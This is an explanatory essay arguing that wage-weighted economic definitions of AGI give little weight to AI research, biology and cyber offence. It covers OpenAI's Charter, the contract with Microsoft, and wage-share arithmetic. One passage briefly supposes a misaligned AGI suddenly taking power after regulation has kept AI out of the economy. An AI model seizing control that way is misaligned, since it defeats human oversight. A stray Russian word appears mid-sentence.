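# The small wage share of AI research, biology and cyber offence, and what it means for economic definitions of AGI

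## What an economic definition of AGI measures

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with abilities about as broad as a person's. People disagree about how to measure that breadth. One popular economic measure is how much paid work an AI could do better than people can. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adopted a definition of this type in 2018, and for several years some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on it.

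An economic definition of AGI weights a skill by what people earn from using it, but some skills that earn very little in total might matter enormously. Suppose an AI could find unnoticed flaws in the software that hospitals, banks and power companies run, and could write programs to exploit them. Few people do this for a living. If the AI could do nothing else, it would have mastered only a tiny share of the world's paid work, measured by wages, but whoever controlled it could break into a great many of the world's computers.

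The three fields with this profile are cyber offence, laboratory biology and AI research (the work of developing and improving AI systems). Each accounts for a very small share of all wages. But an AI that did AI research well might speed up the development of its successors, and an AI that could guide someone through difficult laboratory work might help them make a dangerous pathogen. Wages may not reflect a capability's *strategic weight*, which is how much it changes the speed of AI progress or the chance of a catastrophe, regardless of what anyone pays for it. The question is whether people who worry about these effects can learn much from a measure based on wages.

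### What the Charter leaves open

OpenAI's Charter, a short statement of principles published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition had practical importance for the company because it also promised in the Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to help that rival instead.

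OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to "most economically valuable work" but doesn't say how to measure "most". It could mean most occupations, most hours of work, or the work that earns most of the money, and an AI could outperform people on one of these measures but not another. The words "economically valuable" suggest money. Measuring by money requires choosing which year's prices to use, and the choice matters because AI changes prices. Once software translates contracts for pennies, few people earn a living by translating them, and translation shrinks as a share of total wages. A measure based on current wages therefore gives little weight to work that AI has already taken over. A measure based on an earlier year's wages still counts that work, but becomes outdated as people invent new kinds of work.

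The результат also depends on which tasks are counted. A system with no body cannot lay bricks, so on a literal reading it might score lower even if it did office work superbly. OpenAI also did not say whether the work has to be paid. Parents who look after their own children do unpaid work of obvious economic value, as do volunteers who maintain free software that thousands of companies rely on. Counting only paid work would leave this out, while counting all work would require somebody to invent prices for it.

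Journalists have sometimes changed the wording too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, gives the old definition as a system that can do "all economically valuable work" at least as well as people. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) leaves out economics and says OpenAI defines AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. Replacing "most" with "all" changes what the definition can miss, because a system that can do most economically valuable work may still be unable to do some of it.

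### Weighting tasks by wages

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, filled in most of these blanks. His *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) is part of an attempt to forecast *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from useful but limited to far beyond human ability. He wanted a phrase such as "AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks" to have a definite meaning, so he needed a weight for every task. He used the money people earn while doing the task, divided by all the money people earn:

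weight of task T = (total that all people earn while doing T) ÷ (total that all people earn)

What one person earns while doing T is the time they spend on it multiplied by their hourly pay.

A hypothetical economy has three people, who each work 40 hours a week. A clerk earns $20 an hour and spends 30 hours on correspondence and 10 on bookkeeping. An accountant earns $40 an hour and spends 30 hours on bookkeeping and 10 on correspondence. A software engineer earns $60 an hour and spends 28 hours writing code, 10 on correspondence and 2 looking for unknown security flaws. Together they earn $800 + $1,600 + $2,400 = $4,800 a week.

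| Task | Hours | Money earned doing it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | 50 | $600 + $400 + $600 = $1,600 | 33.3% |
| Bookkeeping | 40 | $200 + $1,200 = $1,400 | 29.2% |
| Writing code | 28 | $1,680 | 35.0% |
| Hunting for flaws | 2 | $120 | 2.5% |

Correspondence takes up the most hours, but writing code has more weight because an hour of the engineer's time counts three times as much as an hour of the clerk's. Hunting for flaws makes up 2.5% of the score, so an AI that could do everything else would score 97.5%. An AI that could only hunt for flaws would score 2.5%, whether the flaws were in a recipe website or in the controls of a dam.

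The same small economy shows how the measure depends on the year the weights come from. If an AI takes over the correspondence and the three people spend the freed hours on their other tasks, the AI can do a third of the work by the old weights but none of it by the new ones, since nobody now earns anything by writing letters. Davidson avoids this by fixing the weights at their 2020 values.

He makes several other choices that OpenAI did not. He restricts the list to cognitive tasks, which he defines broadly as any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak therefore counts, but turning the wrench does not. He gives unpaid work no weight. A task counts only if AI can "readily" perform it, meaning that organisations would find it profitable to do the necessary engineering and rearrange their workflows, and could finish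 within a year if they made it a priority. He leaves running costs aside, arguing that the computing power to run the equivalent of a human brain already cost only about $10 an hour.

The weights affect only partial scores. Davidson uses AGI to mean only a system that can readily perform roughly all cognitive tasks, and to reach 100% an AI must be able to do both the 2.5% task and the 35% one. So anyone who sets the bar at "all", as in Forlini's paraphrase, cannot announce AGI while AI still can't hunt for flaws, though they may be very late in noticing when it can. An AI could meet the Charter's bar of "most" without that ability. It could also reach the 20% mark from which Davidson measures takeoff speed, which is mainly the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. Even "roughly all" could leave out a task with a weight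 of a tenth of a percent.

### Wages, profits and growth

People use the word "economic" for at least two other kinds of measure, and objections tend to wander from one to another.

Wage weighting measures what an AI could do, including work that no employer has yet given it. Revenue and profit measure what a company earns, so they depend on competition, costs and what the company chooses to sell. If four rival firms each had an AI able to do any office job, they might undercut one another until none of them made much money, while a firm with a far weaker system and no rivals might be very profitable. Growth measures track whether the output of the whole economy has begun to rise faster.

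Davidson also uses growth, but to measure the speed of AI takeoff. He distinguishes takeoff in capabilities, which is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human intelligence, from takeoff in impact, which is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world to having a transformative one. He measures takeoff in impact by GDP, for instance by how long annual growth takes to climb from 5% to 20%. He also quotes a test from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Definitions of "transformative AI" that rely on a large jump in growth are similar.

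A skill's small share of wages is a problem for wage-weighted measures of AGI, but much less of one for growth measures. If automated AI research improved every other kind of AI, output would eventually rise, however few researchers had been employed. However, Davidson calls economic metrics lagging indicators and warns that the signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities do. Physical capital can also limit output. In the growth model he uses, unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold as long as capital and technology stay fixed. In his extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost entirely until a misaligned AGI (one whose goals conflict with ours) suddenly takes power. Growth statistics would have given no warning, but a wage-weighted measure of ability might have been near 100% for some time, since the AI could do the work even though the law kept it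 from doing so.

Profit is also an incomplete measure of capability, because a company may earn nothing from a capability it judges too dangerous to sell.

### The agreement with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft tried for years to base a contract on AGI, and in that time they moved from one kind of economic measure to another.

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to fund its research, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The announcement, published under co-founder Greg Brockman's name, describes AGI as a system that can master a field to the level of a world expert, and more fields than any one human. That description has nothing to do with paid work, but the companies' contract stays closer to the Charter. Techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026),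 a copy of an item from The Verge, shows that the 36-page contract defines AGI in nearly the Charter's own words. The contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, the provision gave OpenAI's board the sole authority to declare that AGI had arrived, and the board could then have cut off Microsoft's access to the technology. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about this at the time, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

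A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft set a profit threshold for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes this from The Information's December 2024 report, which drew on documents OpenAI had given to investors. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the threshold as an addition to the work-based definition, so a system would have had to meet both conditions.

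The test is odd because its figure comes from a limit on what investors could collect, not from an estimate of what an AGI could do. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a similar sum, $92 billion, as the target return on its OpenAI investments. The reported wording of the test refers to the ability to make the profit, so a system might in principle have passed before any profit came in. Someone would then have had to judge the system's earning power in advance, for a company that was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

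In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, but gave no criterion for the panel to apply. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified that AGI had been reached. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including post-AGI models, although its exclusivity lasted only until AGI. Neither chief executive had shown much faith in the concept that year. The Decoder recalls that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella had said it would be "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for the companies to award themselves an AGI milestone.

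The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April, both companies published the same terms for an amended agreement (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Neither company explicitly said that the AGI provision was gone, but Willison and The Verge both inferred that it was, and it is hard to see what the provision could still affect.

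### The "AGI era"

Because no payments depended on the word "AGI", OpenAI's leaders could be relaxed about using it. On 3 September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, personally believes the company has reached AGI, and that he ended his briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Forlini quotes him saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and reports his view that AGI had come in pieces rather than in the single big moment he had once predicted. The Next Web reports that he told reporters "I think we're there" and left readers to decide for themselves.

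None of this is a formal declaration of AGI. When a reporter asked Brockman whether OpenAI was making one, he said the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to The New Stack's account, which Siegler (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. (Siegler calls it marketing.) Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*, also separates Brockman's opinion from the company's official position. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, goes further and writes that the company says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI, giving the Charter's definition alongside the claim. But Brockman did not argue from the Charter in any of these accounts. He talked mostly about the model's ability to operate a computer as a person does, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, and did not estimate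 the share of paid work at which Astra beats people.

OpenAI gave the same model a much more definite label. Astra was its first to reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to levels of ability. According to Axios, this means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, which roughly matches the flaw-hunter's 2.5%. OpenAI slowed the release for extra safety testing once it saw that Astra might cross the threshold, and it blocked customers from the most advanced cyber capabilities, whereas the remark about an AGI era led to no such measures.

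### The argument in premises

The worry about wage-weighted definitions comes to this:

1. **Small shares.** AI research, laboratory biology and cyber offence each make up a very small part of all wages.
2. **Large strategic weights.** Ability in any of the three could greatly change the speed of AI progress or the chance of a catastrophe.
3. **Separate arrival.** AI can acquire these skills well before it can do most paid work, or well after.
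4. **Conclusion.** Therefore a bar that weights ability by wages can mislead people about speed and danger. An AI may fall short of the bar when it already has the skills with the most strategic weight, or clear the bar without them.

Let *w* be the combined wage share of the three fields. An AI that has mastered only those fields scores *w*, and an AI that has mastered everything else scores 1 − *w*. If the threshold is one half and *w* is small, the specialist fails and the generalist passes. Raising the threshold to 100% makes the generalist fail too, but it leaves the specialist even further short.

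Premise 3 is the easiest for a defender of economic definitions to dispute. A doctor can use a patient's temperature as a sign of disease because the two usually go together. Similarly, hunting for flaws, designing AI experiments and planning laboratory work may all draw on the general abilities that make an AI good at office work. If so, AI will acquire these skills at about the time its wage-weighted score gets high, and the score will still indicate when AI has them, despite their tiny weights. A defender can make this argument while accepting premises 1 and 2 in full. They could also dispute premise 2 by arguing that employers would pay far more for these skills if the skills really mattered so much.

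## How small the wage shares are

The argument's first premise is that AI research, laboratory biology and cyber offence make up a very small part of all wages. Checking this takes mostly arithmetic, and the US government publishes most of the numbers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives the number of jobs and the mean wage in about 830 occupations as of May 2025. An occupation's wage share is its number of jobs multiplied by its mean wage, divided by all wages. This is Davidson's weight, with occupations in place of tasks.

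The survey puts the whole country at 155,495,730 jobs with a mean wage of $69,770:

155,495,730 × $69,770 ≈ $10.85 trillion

One per cent of American wages is therefore about $108 billion. The survey has no category for AI researchers, people who work with dangerous pathogens or people who break into computers, so the calculation starts with the six closest occupations.

| Occupation | Jobs | Mean wage | Jobs × wage | Share of all wages |
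|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 37,200 | $153,930 | $5.73 billion | 0.05% |
| Microbiologists | 18,940 | $97,600 | $1.85 billion | 0.02% |
| Biochemists and biophysicists | 33,830 | $129,840 | $4.39 billion | 0.04% |
| Medical scientists, except epidemiologists | 172,340 | $116,840 | $20.14 billion | 0.19% |
| Biological technicians | 69,620 | $61,380 | $4.27 billion | 0.04% |
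| Information security analysts | 190,650 | $132,510 | $25.26 billion | 0.23% |
| **All six** | **522,580** | | **$61.64 billion** | **0.57%** |

The six occupations together earn just over 0.5% of American wages. Biology accounts for 0.28%, security for 0.23% and computing research for only 0.05%. For comparison, the country's 3.4 million registered nurses earn about 3.2%.

### A narrower count and a wider one

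Most of the people in these six rows don't do the work that worries people. *Computer and Information Research Scientists*, a careers guide from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, includes people who design programming languages, robots and computer hardware in that occupation. In 2024, 29% of these scientists worked for the federal government and only 6% for software publishers. The same guide describes information security analysts as people who protect an organisation's networks, so that row is mostly defence. A medical scientist may study heart disease for a whole career and never grow a virus.

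A narrow count would include only frontier AI researchers (those who work on the most capable models), offensive security testers (whom companies pay to break into their systems) and the biologists whose skills are closest to making a pathogen. There seems to be no published headcount for the first two groups. AI companies' total staff numbers are a poor substitute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, warns that these can't be compared between companies, because many OpenAI employees work in support roles whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. It also points out that job advertisements show which roles a company is trying to fill, not who works there now, and that a single listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten or none.

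The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, an older edition of the wage survey, breaks down the research scientists by industry. It lists 2,900 at software publishers, with a mean wage of $217,340, and 1,160 in the industry that includes web search companies, with a mean of $287,180. Together they earned $0.96 billion, less than 0.01% of the May 2025 total. That is probably too low for AI research, since an employer could easily report a "research engineer" as a software developer.

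So the narrow count has to rest on guesses. The guesses are that the US has 10,000 frontier AI researchers, that they earn the same $287,180 as the search companies' scientists, and that a tenth of information security analysts do offensive work full time. For biology, the count includes only microbiologists.

- AI researchers: 10,000 × $287,180 ≈ $2.9 billion
- Offensive testers: 19,065 × $132,510 ≈ $2.5 billion
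- Microbiologists: 18,940 × $97,600 ≈ $1.8 billion

These add up to $7.2 billion, or 0.07% of all wages. This figure can be trusted only as a rough estimate.

The generous count adds every software developer in the country to the original six occupations. There are 1,687,890 of them with a mean wage of $148,100, so they earn $250 billion, or 2.3% of all wages, and bring the total to 2.9%. This counts people who write payroll software and phone games as AI researchers. Adding data scientists, the survey's leftover categories for computer occupations and biological scientists, and everyone who teaches biology or computer science at a university would raise the total to only 3.8%.

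| Count | Wages | Share | Share if ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $7.2 billion | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Six occupations | $61.6 billion | 0.57% | 5.7% |
| Six occupations and all software developers | $311.6 billion | 2.9% | 29% |

The narrow count could well be wrong by a factor of ten, and it would hardly matter. A tenfold error in the generous count would matter more, because it would raise the share to 29% of wages. That is not a very small part, and an AI that could do only that work would be past the 20% mark from which Davidson measures takeoff speed, though still well short of half. But it is hard to see where such an error could come from. The generous count already includes a great many people who do none of the relevant work, and it would have to be missing another $2.8 trillion, about a quarter of what all American employees earn.

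### What the survey leaves out

Some of the survey's gaps make the three fields look smaller than they are. The survey leaves out military occupations, so it doesn't count soldiers who attack foreign networks. It samples only employers that pay into unemployment insurance, which excludes ransomware gangs. It covers only the US, Guam, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands, so it misses the hacking units of other governments.

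There is no good payroll figure for state and criminal hackers. Suppose the survey misses as many as 100,000 of them worldwide, each making $200,000 a year. Their pay would total $20 billion, which would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the wage share even if all of it were compared with American wages alone.

Other gaps matter less than they seem to, because they affect both the field's wages and total wages. The survey excludes the self-employed, so it misses freelancers who find security flaws for bounties, but it also misses self-employed plumbers, hairdressers and lawyers. There is no obvious reason to think hackers make up a larger share of the self-employed than of other workers. Similarly, a worldwide count would add Chinese AI researchers and Indian microbiologists, but also the wages of everyone else in China and India. Since much of the best-paid AI research happens in the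 US, AI research's share of wages may even be lower worldwide.

The $10.85 trillion total is somewhat too high. The survey counts a part-time worker as a full job, and for most occupations it calculates annual wages by multiplying hourly pay by 2,080 hours, a full working year. It therefore counts someone who serves coffee for 20 hours a week as earning twice their actual pay. If the true total were a fifth lower and the pay of the six occupations were unchanged, their share would be 0.71% instead of 0.57%.

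The survey also relies partly on old data. The May 2025 estimates combine six rounds of data collected over three years, beginning in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The survey adjusts older wages to the current date, but it may still understate the size of an industry that has grown as fast as AI.

The mismatch between occupations and tasks is harder to quantify. Davidson's weights apply to tasks, and one job can contain many of them. A software developer at a bank may spend an afternoon a month looking for security flaws, and this belongs in the weight for cyber offence even though hacking is not the developer's occupation. Conversely, most of what a microbiologist does in a week, such as writing grant applications and training students, is not laboratory work. The generous count covers most of the first problem, since it includes all of the developers' pay, not just the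 pay for those afternoons. But a task measure would probably give a figure much closer to the narrow count, because developers spend so little of their time on any of the three fields.

Davidson also restricts his list to cognitive tasks, which removes much manual work from the total. If half of all wages paid for cognitive tasks, and all the work in the six occupations were cognitive, the occupations' share would double to 1.1%. In practice, some laboratory work would also be excluded because it is manual.

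### Pay at the AI companies

The best reason to doubt the figure for AI research is that AI researchers are paid extraordinarily well. The survey counts salaries, commissions, tips and production bonuses, but not other bonuses. Its list of included pay does not mention stock, which can be most of a person's pay at the leading AI companies.

A count of salaries alone would miss most of what OpenAI's British subsidiary spends on staff. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports total staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 people. BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year* lists £87 million of this as salaries and £168 million as shares. So salaries were only about a third of the cost. The average cost per person was about £2.3 million, up from £1.1 million the year before.

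The figures for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, cover many more people. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) cites the company's prospectus, which puts the average compensation cost at $106,920 per employee per month in the third quarter of 2026. That monthly cost is more than the average American job pays in a year. At that rate, the annual cost is $1.28 million per employee and $6.8 billion in total.

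Individual researchers can earn far more. Fortune (2025) reported that some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year, and Kabir mentions a researcher who left Meta after a year, having been recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Even a thousand researchers earning $10 million each would earn $10 billion in total, or 0.09% of American wages. The Meta package would come to about 0.01% if Meta had paid $1 billion in a single year.

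The largest number comes from Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplies the $83 offer price by the 1.77 billion shares that employees can buy through options plus the 1.03 billion due to them as restricted stock. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the average at roughly $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees.

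That is accumulated wealth rather than a year's pay. Employees received the awards over several years, and much of the value comes from the rise in the company's valuation since then. The figure also doesn't subtract what employees must pay to exercise their options. It is still useful as an upper limit. The table below adds the various sums to the wages of the six occupations and to total wages, which would also include them. It treats everyone at Anthropic as an AI researcher, including salespeople and lawyers.

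| Added to the six occupations | Amount | New share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.57% |
| Anthropic's pay for a year | $6.8 billion | 0.63% |
| Ten companies with Anthropic's pay | $68 billion | 1.2% |
| All of Anthropic's employee stock, as if it were one year's pay | $232.5 billion | 2.7% |
| Ten companies with that much employee stock, all in one year | $2.3 trillion | 18% |

The pay boom changes the relative sizes of the three fields. In the May 2025 survey, AI research is by far the smallest, but ten companies with Anthropic's pay would make it the largest, at more than twice the share of biology. This hardly matters for definitions of AGI, because about 8.4 million more people would need to earn what Anthropic spends on its average employee for the three fields to reach half of all wages.

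None of these figures include what the companies spend on computing for each researcher, since this is not anybody's wage.

### Two imaginary systems

We can use the wage shares to measure the difference between a definition of AGI that requires AI to do "most" paid work and one that requires it to do "all" of it.

System A can do 60% of paid work, measured by wages, better than people can. It handles accounts, contracts, customer complaints and lesson plans. It can do none of the work in the three fields. It cannot design a useful AI experiment, guide anyone through difficult laboratory work or find an unknown flaw in a piece of software.

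System B can do everything in the three fields and nothing else. It could not reliably book a meeting room.

If "most" means more than half of all wages, System A passes with 60%. System B scores 0.57% on the six occupations and 2.9% on the generous count. Even if the generous count were ten times too low, System B would score 29% and still fail. But System B, unlike System A, could speed up the development of its successors, help someone make a pathogen and break into a hospital's computers. A government that took precautions only against AI that passed the test would take them against System A but not System B.

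Raising the bar helps less than one might expect. Suppose System A keeps improving until it can do all paid work outside the three fields. It then scores 99.43% on the count of six occupations. A bar of 90%, 95% or even 99% would let it through without any of the skills that matter most here. With *w* again standing for the combined share of the three fields, only a bar above 1 − *w* guarantees that a system has any ability in them:

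| Count | *w* | A bar must be above |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.07% | 99.93% |
| Six occupations | 0.57% | 99.43% |
| Six occupations and all software developers | 2.9% | 97.1% |

Even a threshold slightly above these levels guarantees very little. On the count of six occupations, a system that scores 99.9% must have most of the skills, but it could still be unable to do any of the work of computer and information research scientists, because that occupation earns only 0.05% of wages. Anyone measuring an AI's share of paid work is also unlikely to be accurate to within 0.05 percentage points, so a company could easily round its system's score up to 100% in good faith even if the system couldn't do the work of one of the three fields.

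A threshold of exactly 100% does require all three fields, which is the advantage of the stricter definitions, but a system could have every skill in those fields years before it reaches the threshold. Suppose System B starts with those skills and then learns other work worth 10% of all wages each year. It passes the bar of "most" after about five years and reaches 100% after about ten.

If System A improves at the same rate and learns the three fields last, it reaches 100% after about four years, just as it acquires those skills. A warning set at 100% would therefore come on time for a system like A but ten years late for a system like B.

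## Why a wage can fail to show how much a capability matters

A defender of economic definitions can still say that the three fields account for such a small share of wages because their work isn't very important, and that employers would pay more for it if it were.

Although this argument starts from sound economics, pay is a good guide to importance only under certain conditions, and most of them do not hold in the three fields.

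### The value of one more hour

An employer keeps adding hours of work as long as the next hour brings in more than it costs. The wage therefore ends up close to what the last hour is worth to the employer. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), a study of work after AGI, models a competitive economy in which workers earn their marginal contribution, the amount output would fall if one of them stopped working. Bargaining, law and custom also affect actual wages, so the match is only rough.

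The last hour of work may be worth far less than the first. Suppose a hospital is deciding how many security engineers to hire at $130,000 a year. One engineer would prevent $2 million of losses, a second would prevent another $600,000, a third $200,000, a fourth $140,000 and a fifth only $60,000. The hospital hires four, pays them $520,000 and avoids $2.94 million of losses. If one engineer leaves, its losses rise by about one salary, but if all four leave, they rise by more than five times the four salaries combined.

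So a wage roughly measures the effect of a small change, such as having one more or one fewer engineer, but AI may bring much larger changes.

### Hulten's theorem

Economists have a precise version of this idea for the whole economy. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, covers what happens to total output when one sector becomes slightly more or less productive:

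change in total output ≈ sector's share × change in the sector's productivity

In symbols, d log Y = λ × d log A, where Y is total output, A is the sector's productivity and λ is the sector's sales divided by GDP. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives the example of a technology that accounts for 20% of all spending. If it becomes 10% less productive, total output falls by 2%.

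The theorem assumes an efficient economy, in which people and materials already go where they are worth most. Moving them around after a small change gains almost nothing, so only the change's direct effect matters. That effect doesn't depend on who supplies whom or how easily buyers could switch to something else.

The formula normally uses a sector's sales, not its wages. But Baqaee and Farhi (2019) point out in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* that when the change makes workers more productive, the right share is those workers' pay as a fraction of GDP. The six occupations closest to the three fields earn 0.57% of American wages, or about 0.36% of national income if labour receives about 64% of it. A doubling counts as a change of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, so doubling the productivity of everyone in these occupations would raise output by about 0.25%. Doubling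 it only for computer and information research scientists, the closest match to AI researchers, would raise output by about 0.02%.

### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the theorem to estimate what AI will do for the economy. He reasons that as long as AI works by making individual tasks cheaper, the productivity gain depends only on the fraction of tasks it affects and the average saving on each. In an article for Fortune (2024), he put the fraction at 4.6% over the next decade and the average saving at about 14%. Multiplying these gives a rise in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) of roughly 0.64% over ten years, close to the 0.66% he reports from more exact figures. This is about 0.06% a year.

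In November 2025 Anthropic used the same theorem and got a far higher estimate. It had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 Claude conversations would have taken with and without AI, and the typical time saving was about 80%. It then weighted each task by the time workers spend on it and by their occupation's share of all wages, which is almost the same as Davidson's weighting. Anthropic estimated that if the whole economy adopted the AI of that time over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year and total factor productivity by an extra 1.1%.

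*AI Economics* (2026) attributes the entire gap between the two estimates to the assumed gain per task, since Acemoglu relied on controlled experiments. But adoption must also play some part, because Anthropic assumed that everyone would use AI for every task in its sample, while Acemoglu counted only tasks he expected AI to affect meaningfully within the decade. In January 2026 Anthropic accounted for how often Claude fails, which cut its estimate by about half, according to The Decoder. Anthropic also assumed that AI's abilities would stay at their 2025 level for ten years, but later models are already more capable than that.

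For the three fields, it hardly matters which estimate is right. Both weight a gain in AI research or microbiology by that field's share of the economy, so even an enormous gain there would barely change the total.

### Large changes

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with electricity production, each of which had sales of roughly 4% of US GDP. A large loss of productivity would do more damage in electricity production, because most businesses can't replace electricity, while Walmart's customers can shop elsewhere. The theorem implies equal damage because the two have similar sales.

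The *elasticity of substitution* captures this difference by measuring how easily one input can replace another. If it is exactly 1, each sector's share stays constant and the theorem holds for changes of any size. If it is below 1, the scarce input limits total output. The studies that Baqaee and Farhi cite put it well below 1 between the products of different industries, and sometimes close to zero in the short run. Firms within an industry replace each other more easily, so losing one supermarket chain does less harm than losing all of them. For the oil shocks of the 1970s, Baqaee and Farhi's correction nearly triples the estimated damage, from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

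A small sector shows the effect clearly. Suppose it accounts for 1% of the economy, the elasticity is 0.5, and nobody can change jobs. Let A be the sector's productivity compared with before. Baqaee and Farhi's formula for this case, with *s* for the sector's share and θ for the elasticity, is

Y = [*s* × A^((θ−1)/θ) + (1 − *s*)]^(θ/(θ−1))

With θ = 0.5, both exponents become −1, which leaves

Y = 1 ÷ (0.01/A + 0.99)

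If productivity falls tenfold, A is 0.1 and Y is 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.99) = 0.917, so output falls by 8.3%, compared with 2.3% under Hulten's theorem. If productivity rises tenfold, Y is 1 ÷ (0.001 + 0.99) = 1.009, so output rises by 0.9%, compared with 2.3% under the theorem.

Workers can move between sectors if they have time, and this softens the losses. The table gives the results for both cases.

| Sector's productivity | Hulten's theorem | Nobody changes jobs | Everyone can change jobs |
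|---|---|---|---|
| Falls a hundredfold | −4.5% | −49.7% | −15.8% |
| Falls tenfold | −2.3% | −8.3% | −4.2% |
| Rises tenfold | +2.3% | +0.9% | +1.4% |
| Rises a hundredfold | +4.7% | +1.0% | +1.8% |
| Rises without limit | No limit | +1.0% | +2.0% |

This partly supports and partly weakens the argument against economic definitions. Small shares greatly understate the damage that losing an essential input can do, but they overstate the benefit of a huge improvement. Even if AI made a sector with a 1% share infinitely productive, total output would rise by no more than 2%.

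Jones and Tonetti call essential tasks that are hard to replace "weak links". In the model in their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so total output stays finite even if machines do some of the tasks in infinite quantities. Computers, for example, still need somebody to decide what to compute. The Conversable Economist (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, though its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

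*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI, because most of them have to be automated before growth can take off. But they may also speed up the risks, because breaking a single link can be very damaging. Jones gives the example of someone who misuses an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

The share that matters in the example is that of the sector hackers attack, such as electricity or payments, because its productivity falls tenfold. Output would hardly change if every penetration tester in the country stopped work for a month. A wage-weighted definition counts the attacker's skill by what people earn from hacking, which is unrelated to how badly the economy needs the target. Similarly, a microbiologist's pay doesn't reflect how many other people an epidemic would keep from working.

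### Inputs that change the growth rate

Hulten's theorem compares output before a change with output after it. This works well for a better dishwasher, which saves a restaurant the same amount of labour every day, but less well for research, which can change how quickly the economy improves.

A modest rise in growth soon outweighs a one-off gain. Suppose better research raises annual growth from 2% to 2.5%. After 30 years the economy is about 16% larger than it would have been, and the gap is still widening. In the earlier calculation, doubling the productivity of all six occupations raised output once, by 0.25%.

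Anthropic acknowledges that its estimate leaves out the possibility that AI could speed up or automate science. Wages partly reflect this possibility, since an AI company that offers a researcher millions of dollars is paying partly for profits it expects from future models. But the company can't collect everything its discoveries are worth, because rivals copy them and customers get better products for less money. It also wouldn't pay a researcher more because a discovery brought a catastrophe closer for everyone else.

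The historical evidence suggests that a snapshot of today's work misses a great deal. Jones and Tonetti estimate how much American productivity would have grown if businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for any new tasks. By their estimate, 87% of the growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. Most of the benefit came from handing more tasks to fast-improving machines, and an inventor's share of wages in 1950 would have given no hint of it. (This depends on a rather unusual measurement. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks had been automated in each year.)

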